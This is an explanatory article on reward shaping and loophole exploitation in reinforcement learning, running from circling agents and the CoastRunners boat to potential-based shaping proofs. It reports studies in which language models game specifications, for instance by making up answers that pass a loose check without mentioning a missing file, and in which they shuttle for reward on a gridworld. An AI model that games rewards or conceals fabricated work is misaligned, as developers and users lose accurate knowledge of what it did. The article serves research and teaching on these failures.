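# Loophole exploitation under naively shaped rewards: cases from navigation agents to language models

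## Task objectives, auxiliary rewards and loopholes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. Researchers have trained game players and robot controllers this way, and AI companies use the same method on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Because training responds only to the reward, a designer who wants a car to finish a race, or a chatbot to answer correctly, has to define a reward that stands for that goal. Sometimes the agent learns behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the goal.

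An untrained agent almost never achieves the real goal, so the designer may add smaller rewards for signs of progress, such as passing a checkpoint. The agent may then exploit these rewards by collecting them without ever achieving the goal.

### A small driving task

Imagine a car that must get through ten junctions to reach a finish line. Every junction has three exits. One leads on towards the finish and the other two are dead ends, where the attempt is over. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here simply the junction where the car stands. An *action* is the choice of an exit. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; it starts out random, and training adjusts it. Suppose the reward is 10 for crossing the line and 0 for everything else. Training then pushes the policy towards a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards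 over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A faultless drive crosses the line on the tenth move, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9.

The *task objective* is what the designer wants, in this case crossing the line, and this reward expresses it exactly. But the reward is nearly useless at the start of training. A car that picks exits at random gets through all ten junctions on average once in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ attempts. Practitioners call a reward this rare sparse. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, whether it failed at the first junction or the ninth, so the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from.

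So the designer paints a marker on the road after each of the first nine junctions and gives a reward of 1 whenever the car crosses one. A random driver now receives some reward on one attempt in three and can learn the junctions one after another. The marker reward is an *auxiliary reward*, an extra reward for something that the designer expects to accompany progress on the task objective. Adding such rewards to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*.

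On this map the markers do no harm. But suppose that one of the wrong exits at the fourth junction is a side street that leads back to the third. The car can now drive round the block forever, crossing the marker after the third junction on every second move. The discount factor determines whether circling has a higher return than finishing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing has a return of 10.0 and circling a return of 6.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing has a return of 17.8 and circling a return of 51.2. A designer who tested the reward at $\gamma = 0.9$, found that it worked, and then raised $\gamma$ to make the agent more far-sighted would have opened the loophole without changing the reward.

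*Naive shaping* is adding an auxiliary reward without checking whether the agent can earn it while neglecting the task. *Loophole exploitation* is behaviour that scores highly on the reward as written and poorly on the task objective.

People with training in the field readily make this mistake. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 30 participants, most of them students at American research universities, who all had some background in reinforcement learning. They had an hour to train a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The task objective was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and the creature could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or sated and thirsty or not. Every available learning algorithm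 could cope with a reward for being sated alone, but 97% of participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy, on at least one layout of the grid, did worse at the task than the best possible policy.

One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being sated and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for sated and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. These values seem a reasonable ranking of the situations, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, because staying put earns 0.3 per step while fetching food eventually means a thirsty walk back at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues trace most of the errors to participants judging how good each situation was, which 83% did, while only about 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. The 53% is not an estimate for professional projects, because the study covered one toy grid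 and an hour's work. Shaping is also not a mistake in itself. The same paper cites earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, in which the best-performing reward on a version of this grid also rewarded a hungry agent for having quenched its thirst, but by only 0.04 per step, compared with at least 0.5 for eating.

### How language models receive reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The terms from the driving task still apply. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. However, there is no equivalent of the finish line, because no instrument detects whether an answer was helpful.

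Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this with comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and in the usual set-up the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

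so that only the difference between the scores matters. The score then serves as the reward while the language model trains. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity that training maximises on average is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

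where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one from which training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the trained model produces far more often than the reference model did has to earn a correspondingly higher score. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores are little better than guesses. The penalty limits only the distance travelled. A drift towards better answers costs exactly as much as an equally large drift towards flattery.

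In mathematics and programming, a script can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against a set of tests. This is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result, so even a long derivation gets a single score at the end. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps instead, using human graders or a model trained on their grades. Like rewards for passing markers along a road, these scores might let a model collect reward without making progress.

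All of these signals are *proxies*, measurable quantities that training optimises in place of the task objective. A reward learned from people can still differ from that objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that a reward model can be wrong because the people who gave the feedback were fooled, or because it generalises poorly to behaviour they never judged.

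### Loopholes and other failures

The circling car does badly at the task but earns a very high reward, which distinguishes it from failures that can look similar. A car that keeps running into dead ends also does not finish, but its return is low too because it lacks skill. More training may correct that, but it only makes the circling car better at circling.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose a car is rewarded only for crossing the finish line, which happens to lie to the north on every training map. A car that has learned to head north will succeed every time in training. If the line is then moved to the south, the car will still drive north and get no reward. More varied training maps would help here, but rewriting the reward would not, because it was already correct. An agent might also raise its score by interfering with the system that computes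 or stores the reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, called reward tampering.

The test is imprecise in borderline cases because one of the two scores depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected ways to get a high score. At the bad end, an agent flips a Lego block it was supposed to stack. At the other end is Move 37, which astonished human experts and was pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to draw the line between the two. Formal definitions of a hackable proxy also require a true objective to compare with the written one. In practice, most of the well-known cases are so close to the bad end that nobody disputes them.

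The literature also uses other terms for this behaviour. "Specification gaming", the term Krakovna and colleagues use, means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It covers more than the exploitation of auxiliary rewards, including, for instance, simulated robots that exploit a bug in the physics. "Reward hacking" is used even more loosely. Some writers apply it only to what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule, including by a finished model.

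### Where the cases come from

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Researchers mention in passing, in a paper about something else, that an early version of the reward led to odd behaviour, and say how they fixed it. Such a remark can be reliable about the mechanism, but it seldom gives the number of runs. In a controlled experiment, like the one with the hungry creature, researchers set the conditions beforehand and count the results. A company that publishes a post-mortem on its own system can draw on data that no outsider has, but it also decides how much to tell. An early example is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the source of the often-repeated story of a boat in a racing game that circled for points. Repetition can make a case look better documented than it is. The AI Incident Database lists the same boat as *Incident 65*, with OpenAI's post as the only report.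 A machine-assigned label dates the problem to after deployment, although the entry describes an experiment.

Two collections supply a large share of the examples in circulation. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, created one of them in 2018 by merging several older lists, and opened it to submissions. By April 2020 it held around 60 cases. It includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. People have mainly used it in arguments, because dozens of examples together make it harder to dismiss each loophole as something a more careful designer would have closed.

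The other collection comes from digital evolution, where researchers copy, mutate and select programs according to a score called the fitness function, which serves as the reward. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) sent a call for stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 first-hand anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. The anecdotes fall into four groups, covering misspecified fitness functions, software and hardware bugs, solutions that were better than anyone expected, and resemblances to biology. Only the first group consists of loopholes in the sense used here. In one of its stories, the task was to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

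Lehman and colleagues report that researchers tend to see loophole exploitation as an obstacle, so they fix the bug and publish the experiment they had meant to run, and the episode is retold as a joke at conferences. They also warn that hindsight bias leads readers to underrate how hard a loophole was to foresee once someone has explained it.

These collections can't show how often loopholes occur, because nobody submits the training runs in which the shaped reward worked. The editors of the 2018 paper called their selection a "greatest hits", which favours cases that make good stories. But collections also miss many loopholes. An agent that loses a few per cent of its performance to a badly weighted bonus may never be noticed, unlike a somersaulting robot, and many of the loopholes that people did notice went unpublished. For the same reasons, the number of cases of each type in a collection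 is little evidence of which type is more common. Lehman and colleagues call the gap between intended and actual selection probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but they base this on experience rather than a count.

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models exploit loopholes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, the model must complete a batch of tasks, but one of the task files is empty. The prompt explains that a loose automatic check requires an answer in the right format for every task. A model counts as gaming the specification if it makes up an answer that passes the check and does not mention the missing file. Every frontier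 model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with more reinforcement learning did so more often than its predecessor, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Because the researchers built each setting to contain an exploit, and mostly an easy one, these figures measure how often models use an available exploit, not how often ordinary rewards contain one.

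## Agents that circle to collect the same reward

The car that drives round the block is hypothetical, but agents in several experiments have done much the same. They could collect a reward for apparent progress, undo that progress with little or no penalty, and collect the reward again.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

In an early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. In a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), Randløv explains that the agent received readings of the bicycle's lean and of its handlebars, and decided at every step how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. While it was learning to balance, its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. The longest of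 the first 151 rides covered seven metres, and an agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. An agent that fell so often wouldn't reach a distant goal by accident, so a reward for arriving would have been extremely sparse.

Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise riding away from it. By their own account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They remark that the reward function "actually rewarded" this.

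A bicycle circling far from the goal spends half of each lap getting nearer to it and the other half getting farther away. If the circle has a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres nearer and then 100 metres farther away, but only the approach affects the reward. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, ten laps earned as much as riding to a goal a kilometre away, and further laps earned more.

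Circling was not necessarily the best policy. On the same assumption, a straight ride earns about three times as much reward per metre as a circle, because all of its distance counts. Circling earns more in total only if reaching the goal ends the ride and rewards from later laps aren't discounted too heavily. Randløv and Alstrøm claim only that circling earned reward. The agent may have settled into circles because they already earned reward and it had not yet learned to hold a course.

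The original circles were up to 100 metres across and lay around the start, but retellings tend to lose this detail. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, write that the agent got "distracted" and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward forever, which makes the behaviour sound like a small, neat loop next to the goal.

Adding the missing penalty can stop the circling. The final system in the 1998 paper did learn to balance and then ride to the goal, and Klassen's slides show the effect of a penalty on a much simpler problem, in which four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that shuttles between two positions gains 1 every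 two moves. Without discounting, the total from shuttling eventually exceeds any reward for finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, the agent loses 2 every two moves by shuttling.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the problem on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. One agent received an extra point for every move right or down, the directions that lead towards the goal, and no penalty for moving back. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, its performance got worse over time as it learned to collect points by going in circles. Another agent received the same hints in a form that gave no extra points overall for going in a loop. It learned considerably faster than an agent without any hints, so the first agent's problem was the form of the hints rather than their content.

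A soccer-playing agent learned a much smaller loop, staying next to the ball and vibrating so that it touched the ball as often as it could. Andre and Teller had rewarded the agent for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and each touch earned the same reward whether or not the ball had gone anywhere useful. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) report the case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Because their account is second-hand, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how readily an agent learns this behaviour. A natural repair would be to reward movement of the ball towards the opponents' goal and subtract the same amount when it rolls back. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward, and prove which form prevents agents from gaining extra reward by going in loops.

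### When a loop is worth more than finishing

A designer might expect a big enough prize at the end to keep the agent on course. As with the car, how big it has to be depends on the discount factor. Suppose that a loop pays 10 every ten steps, while the finish pays 100 after 50 steps and nothing on the way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that circles forever has a return of

$$10\gamma^{9} + 10\gamma^{19} + 10\gamma^{29} + \dots = \frac{10\gamma^{9}}{1-\gamma^{10}} \approx 95.5$$

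and an agent that finishes has a return of

$$100\gamma^{49} \approx 61.1$$

The reward for finishing is ten times the reward for a lap, but circling still gives a higher discounted return. Finishing would give the higher return only if its reward were more than about 156. At $\gamma = 0.999$, this threshold rises to about 1,045.

Changing the reward for circling is more reliable. The designer can reward the agent only the first time it reaches the checkpoint, or penalize it for moving back behind the checkpoint. The table shows the return from circling forever under each rule, assuming that the agent moves back five steps after each reward.

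| Rule for the checkpoint | Loop, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Loop, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 on every lap | 95.5 | 995.5 |
| Pays 10 the first time only | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Pays 10, costs 5 to fall back | 50.1 | 500.2 |
| Pays 10, costs 10 to fall back | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| *For comparison: finishing* | *61.1* | *95.2* |

With a one-time checkpoint, finishing returns far more than looping at either discount factor. A penalty for going back works equally well if it is as large as the reward. A penalty half that size makes looping worth less than finishing at 0.99, but at 0.999 looping is worth five times as much as finishing, because each lap still yields a net reward of 5 and later laps are discounted less. Even the full penalty leaves the loop with a small positive return, because each penalty comes later than the reward it cancels and is discounted slightly more.

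Both fixes require keeping track of the agent's progress. If a checkpoint gives a reward only once, the state has to record whether the agent has already passed it. Otherwise the first and later visits look identical to the agent, although only the first is rewarded. Klassen's slides include a grid in which the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the state records the flags collected so far. Penalizing lost progress requires a way to detect it, which is easy on a track and much harder when a language model repeats steps in a written solution.

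### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that was part of an internal OpenAI benchmark for racing games. OpenAI was training agents on it in 2016. Most players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used this score as the reward and added none for progress, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

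The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Strictly speaking, this isn't naive shaping, because OpenAI adopted the game's existing score as a proxy. Its mistake was to assume that a score meant for human players would produce the same behaviour in an agent that responds only to the score. The targets roughly mark the route, but human players also know that they are in a race. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark score, with its 20 percent margin, would have concluded that the agent was a somewhat better racer than a person, and would have had to watch the boat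 to see the problem.

OpenAI proposes remedies in its post but doesn't test them on the game. The agent could learn from recordings of people playing, most of whom would try to complete the course. People could also rate its attempts, and OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish, although OpenAI warns that this inference could be wrong in an unfamiliar game. A narrower fix, based on the arithmetic above, would be to count each target only the first time it is hit. The lagoon would then be worth three hits, and the boat would have to travel along the course to score more. This would stop the circling but still reward hitting targets rather than winning, so the boat might detour to collect every target before finishing.

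### The same race on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, recreates the boat race in a form small enough to calculate by hand. The paper presents a set of simple environments, each with a reward that the agent receives and a performance score that it never sees. The boat race takes place on a ring of eight cells around a wall, with an arrow pointing clockwise in the middle of each side. The agent earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 on every step. The hidden score is the amount of clockwise movement minus the amount of anticlockwise movement.

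A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$. An agent can also step onto an arrow, step back off it and repeat. Each pair of steps earns $3 - 2 = 1$, or 4 in eight steps. Over an episode of 100 steps both policies earn 50, but the agent that steps back and forth makes no progress.

In CoastRunners, looping earned more reward than racing. Here the two behaviors earn the same reward at every step. A boat doing laps earns 2 for entering an arrow cell, loses 1 moving on to the corner, then earns 2 again, and a shuttling boat gets the same sequence. Changing the discount factor or lengthening the episode therefore can't make either behavior score higher than the other.

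Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to dither back and forth instead of completing the race. Since both policies earn the same reward, the agents most likely learned to dither because it is easier. Dithering requires the right action in only two cells, compared with eight for a lap, and an agent that already dithers reliably gains nothing by changing.

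Leike and colleagues raise the objection that this is unfair to the agent, which cannot know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn reward. They reply that the mismatch is deliberate, because real reward functions will contain mistakes and they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. That may be a reasonable aim for research, but a designer with access to the reward could more simply subtract 3 whenever the boat backs off an arrow cell. This would leave the value of a lap unchanged and make stepping back and forth lose 2 every two steps.

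A later experiment used a very similar reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) studies how trained networks can vary, starting from ten well-behaved boat racers. The researchers trained these agents on the hidden score, which rewards each clockwise move and penalises each move back, because an agent trained on the original reward finds the exploit by itself.

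### Language models on the same track

Unlike A2C and Rainbow, a language model has been trained on text about boats, arrows and races, so it might recognise the track and drive round it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and tested four models from 2025. The models received the grid, the symbol that stood for them and a list of possible moves, but no description of the objective or the reward. Each played 100 episodes of 50 steps, with a record of its last four steps. Çağatan and Zhao then repeated the boat race with one of the models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, telling it to complete laps.

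A perfect racer would get a hidden score of 50 in that many steps and a reward of 25. A perfect shuttler would also get a reward of 25, with a hidden score of about 0. (Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum reward at roughly 50, which fits the 100-step episodes of the original.)

| Model and instruction | Hidden score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no goal stated | −14.0 | −19.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, no goal stated | 12.7 | 9.4 |
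| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal stated | −9.1 | −19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal stated | 48.4 | 24.1 |

The Thinking model, which reasons at length before each move, drove almost perfect laps without anyone telling it to. GPT-5-mini, however, fell into the loop. In one episode it began shuttling between two cells after step 36 and continued even though it had noted the oscillation in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a stable tendency, since a higher reasoning setting raised the hidden score only to 21.2.

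These results are weaker evidence of loophole exploitation than they may seem. An agent that exploits a loophole earns a high reward, but GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4 out of 25. Its positive hidden score also means it made about a lap and a half of net progress per episode on average. Çağatan and Zhao call the behaviour of the Instruct model without a goal "a clear exploit", but that model lost almost 20 points per episode. Bad play, or not knowing what to do, explains such a score better than a loophole does.

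Telling the Instruct model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, a little over halfway to the Thinking model's result, so the instructions evidently mattered. Çağatan and Zhao stress the remaining gap and conclude that the prompt was not the main problem. But the gap is between two different models, so it may reflect how well each one can steer. They did not repeat the test with GPT-5-mini, the model they show looping.

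Stating the reward in the prompt would not resolve this either. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a prompt for the same track that gives the values of 3 and −1 and tells the model to maximise reward over 20 steps. A model that shuttles for all 20 steps follows these instructions exactly and earns 10, the maximum possible reward.

Çağatan and Zhao got a clearer result when they used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reward. Their algorithm has the model play several episodes from the same start and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no gap between reward and hidden score. During training, models of every size converged on stepping back and forth on a single arrow cell. The two largest reached a reward of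 about 22 out of 25 with a hidden score near 0, although the budget ran out before the largest had fully converged. This is loophole exploitation in the full sense, and the reward produced it, because the untrained models did not behave this way.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the shuttling to a failure of exploration. They argue that the models are competent enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, so they never try a full lap. That may well be true, but it can't be the whole explanation on this track, because laps and shuttling earn the same reward at every step. Even if a model did try a lap, training would not favour it. More exploration therefore could not be expected to fix the boat race. Çağatan and Zhao found that a small bonus for varied choices made no difference, and a large one reduced the models' output to incoherent text. They also tried prompts that encourage exploration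 and a finer way of crediting individual steps, but reported those results only for other gridworlds. None of these measures changes the reward. Whether a model tries a lap would matter only if laps earned more than shuttling, which a penalty for backing off an arrow cell would achieve.

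## Shaping by potential differences, and the limits of its guarantee

Taking a reward back when the agent loses the progress that earned it stops most circling. But in the checkpoint example a full penalty still left the loop with a small positive return, and a designer would have to work out a new penalty for every task. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper gives a general rule. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the *potential*, to every state $s$, with higher numbers for more promising states. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to a new state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

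$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor already used in the return. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, an optimal policy being one that no other policy beats on expected return.

The potential is like altitude. A hiker who earns a euro for each metre of climb and pays one back for each metre of descent can't profit from walking in circles, because every round trip ends at the altitude where it began. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalises this comparison by treating $F$ as the gradient of the potential, like a force field in physics in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

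### Why a loop earns nothing

Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. In a task that never ends, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

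For example, a block might have four junctions, A, B, C and D, with potentials of 2, 5, 9 and 4. The table shows the shaping reward for driving around it once.

| Move | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 4 | 3.1 |
| C to D | −5 | −5.4 |
| D to A | −2 | −2.2 |
| Plain sum | 0 | −2.0 |

Without discounting, the shaping rewards over the lap sum to zero. Rewarding only the gains, as in the bicycle experiment, would have given the lap a total of 7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, later rewards also count for less, so the first lap contributes −0.69 to the return. Endless laps contribute −2, which equals $-\Phi(A)$, the same as any other endless route from A.

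The $\gamma$ inside $F$ also removes the small net gain left over in the checkpoint example. Suppose the potential is 10 beyond the checkpoint and 0 before it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, crossing now gives a shaping reward of 9.9, each further step beyond the checkpoint gives −0.1, and falling back gives −10. The discounted sum of these rewards over each lap is exactly zero.

### The same result, one decision at a time

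Klassen presents a proof that looks at single decisions instead of whole journeys. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where $R$ is the base reward, meaning the reward before shaping, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might follow. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average:

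$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is again a Bellman equation, with reward $R + F$ and values $Q^* - \Phi$, so those are the optimal values of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

The same identity holds for policies that are not optimal. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best one in the original task also falls exactly 5 points short in the shaped task, so an agent that learns a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task has also learned one for the original.

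Neither derivation assumes that $R$ is a good reward. Potential shaping would have helped with the soccer player that vibrated next to the ball, because the added reward for touches caused that behavior. It would not have repaired CoastRunners, where the base reward, the game's score, made circling worth more than finishing. Adding a potential that rose along the course would not have changed the difference in return between circling and finishing.

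### Why other forms can fail

The second half of the 1999 theorem is that if $F$ is not a potential difference, then for some combination of transition rules and base reward, no optimal policy for the shaped reward is optimal for the original.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players and gives a counterexample modelled on the original proof. It has three states, and the agent can go from the first to the third either directly or through the second. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and that the designer adds 3 for every forward move, so the detour collects 6 in shaping reward and the direct route 3. Suppose also that the base reward is 1.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Without shaping, the direct route is better, earning 1.5 against 0. With shaping, the detour is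 better, earning 6 against 4.5. Lu and colleagues set the direct route's base reward to half the difference in shaping reward between the routes, so shaping always reverses which route is better.

The theorem proves only that such a task exists, and the designer's own task may not be one. The marker rewards on the ten-junction road, for example, did no harm until a side street was added to the map. With a potential difference, the designer doesn't need to check the map to know that the shaping is safe.

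In its original form, the second half of the result assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible. Jenner and colleagues object that designers usually know something, for example that an agent on a grid can't jump across it, even if they don't know where the walls are. For discounted tasks that never end, they prove that potential differences remain the only safe addition under a much weaker condition. Wherever two different states could follow the current one, the designer must be unable to rule out that different actions lead to them. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition. A designer who knows the whole task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

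### Distances and flags

A potential of zero everywhere is safe because it adds no shaping reward, but for the same reason it doesn't help the agent learn. The ideal potential is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return that an optimal policy obtains from state $s$. Lu and colleagues show that with this potential an agent needs to compare only the immediate rewards of its actions, because the potential already accounts for later rewards. A designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the task, so in practice designers aim for a reasonable estimate of it.

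Ng and colleagues tried such estimates in two grid experiments, which Klassen's slides describe. In one of them the start and the goal lie in opposite corners, every step costs 1 and there is no discounting. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent can expect to advance about 0.8 cells per step. The estimated cost of reaching the goal is therefore the distance divided by 0.8, where distance counts horizontal and vertical steps:

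$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the goal}}{0.8}$$

A step towards the goal now earns $-1 + 1.25 = 0.25$, and a step away earns −2.25. Before shaping, both earned −1, and the agent could tell them apart only after reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with no shaping and with half the potential, under which a step forward earns −0.375 and a step back −1.625. Half the potential is a much worse estimate of $V^*$, but the agent can still tell immediately which step is better.

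The other experiment deals with checkpoints. The agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five subgoals. If the whole trip takes about $t$ steps and the agent has completed $n$ subgoals, the potential is

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

The 0.5 is there because an agent between two subgoals is on average halfway to the next one. With $t = 50$, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 with each flag to −5 after the fourth, and reaches 0 at the goal. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes that thinking in potentials helps designers find shaping rewards that are useful in practice.

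Potential-based shaping is a sound way to reward checkpoints. Walking over the same flag again leaves the potential unchanged and earns nothing. It is also safer than a plain one-time bonus, which can still reward a detour. If an optional flag carries a one-time bonus of 10 and each step has a penalty of 1, a detour of fewer than ten steps to fetch the flag increases the total reward. If the flag instead raises the potential by 10, the agent gains 10 when it picks up the flag and loses 10 when it enters the goal, where the potential is 0. The net effect of the detour is then only the penalty for its steps.

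### Episodes that end

That last example works only because the potential at the goal is zero. Most training is split into episodes that end when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. The agent's choices affect where an episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two exits. The good exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the bad exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the good exit is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ after shaping and the bad exit is worth $1000\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the bad exit when $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use does.

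Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero. In the 2017 paper he explains that this fails because the same misleading difference can occur one step before the exits. He instead sets the *potential* to zero wherever an episode stops, so the final move subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes that pass through it.

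The potential must be zero when an episode ends at a time limit, as well as when it ends at the goal. An undiscounted task might give a base reward of 5 for reaching the goal, with a potential of 0 at the start, 9 next to the goal and 0 in the goal. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero when time runs out, an agent totals 5 by entering the goal but 9 by waiting next to it until the time limit. The shaping has created a loophole that the original task did not have. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit closes it, but if the state doesn't include the time remaining, the agent can't predict when the final deduction will come, which can make learning noisier.

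### What the learner does with a potential

The theorem compares finished policies. It does not bound how long an agent takes to find a good one, and real training stops long before the agent has tried every alternative.

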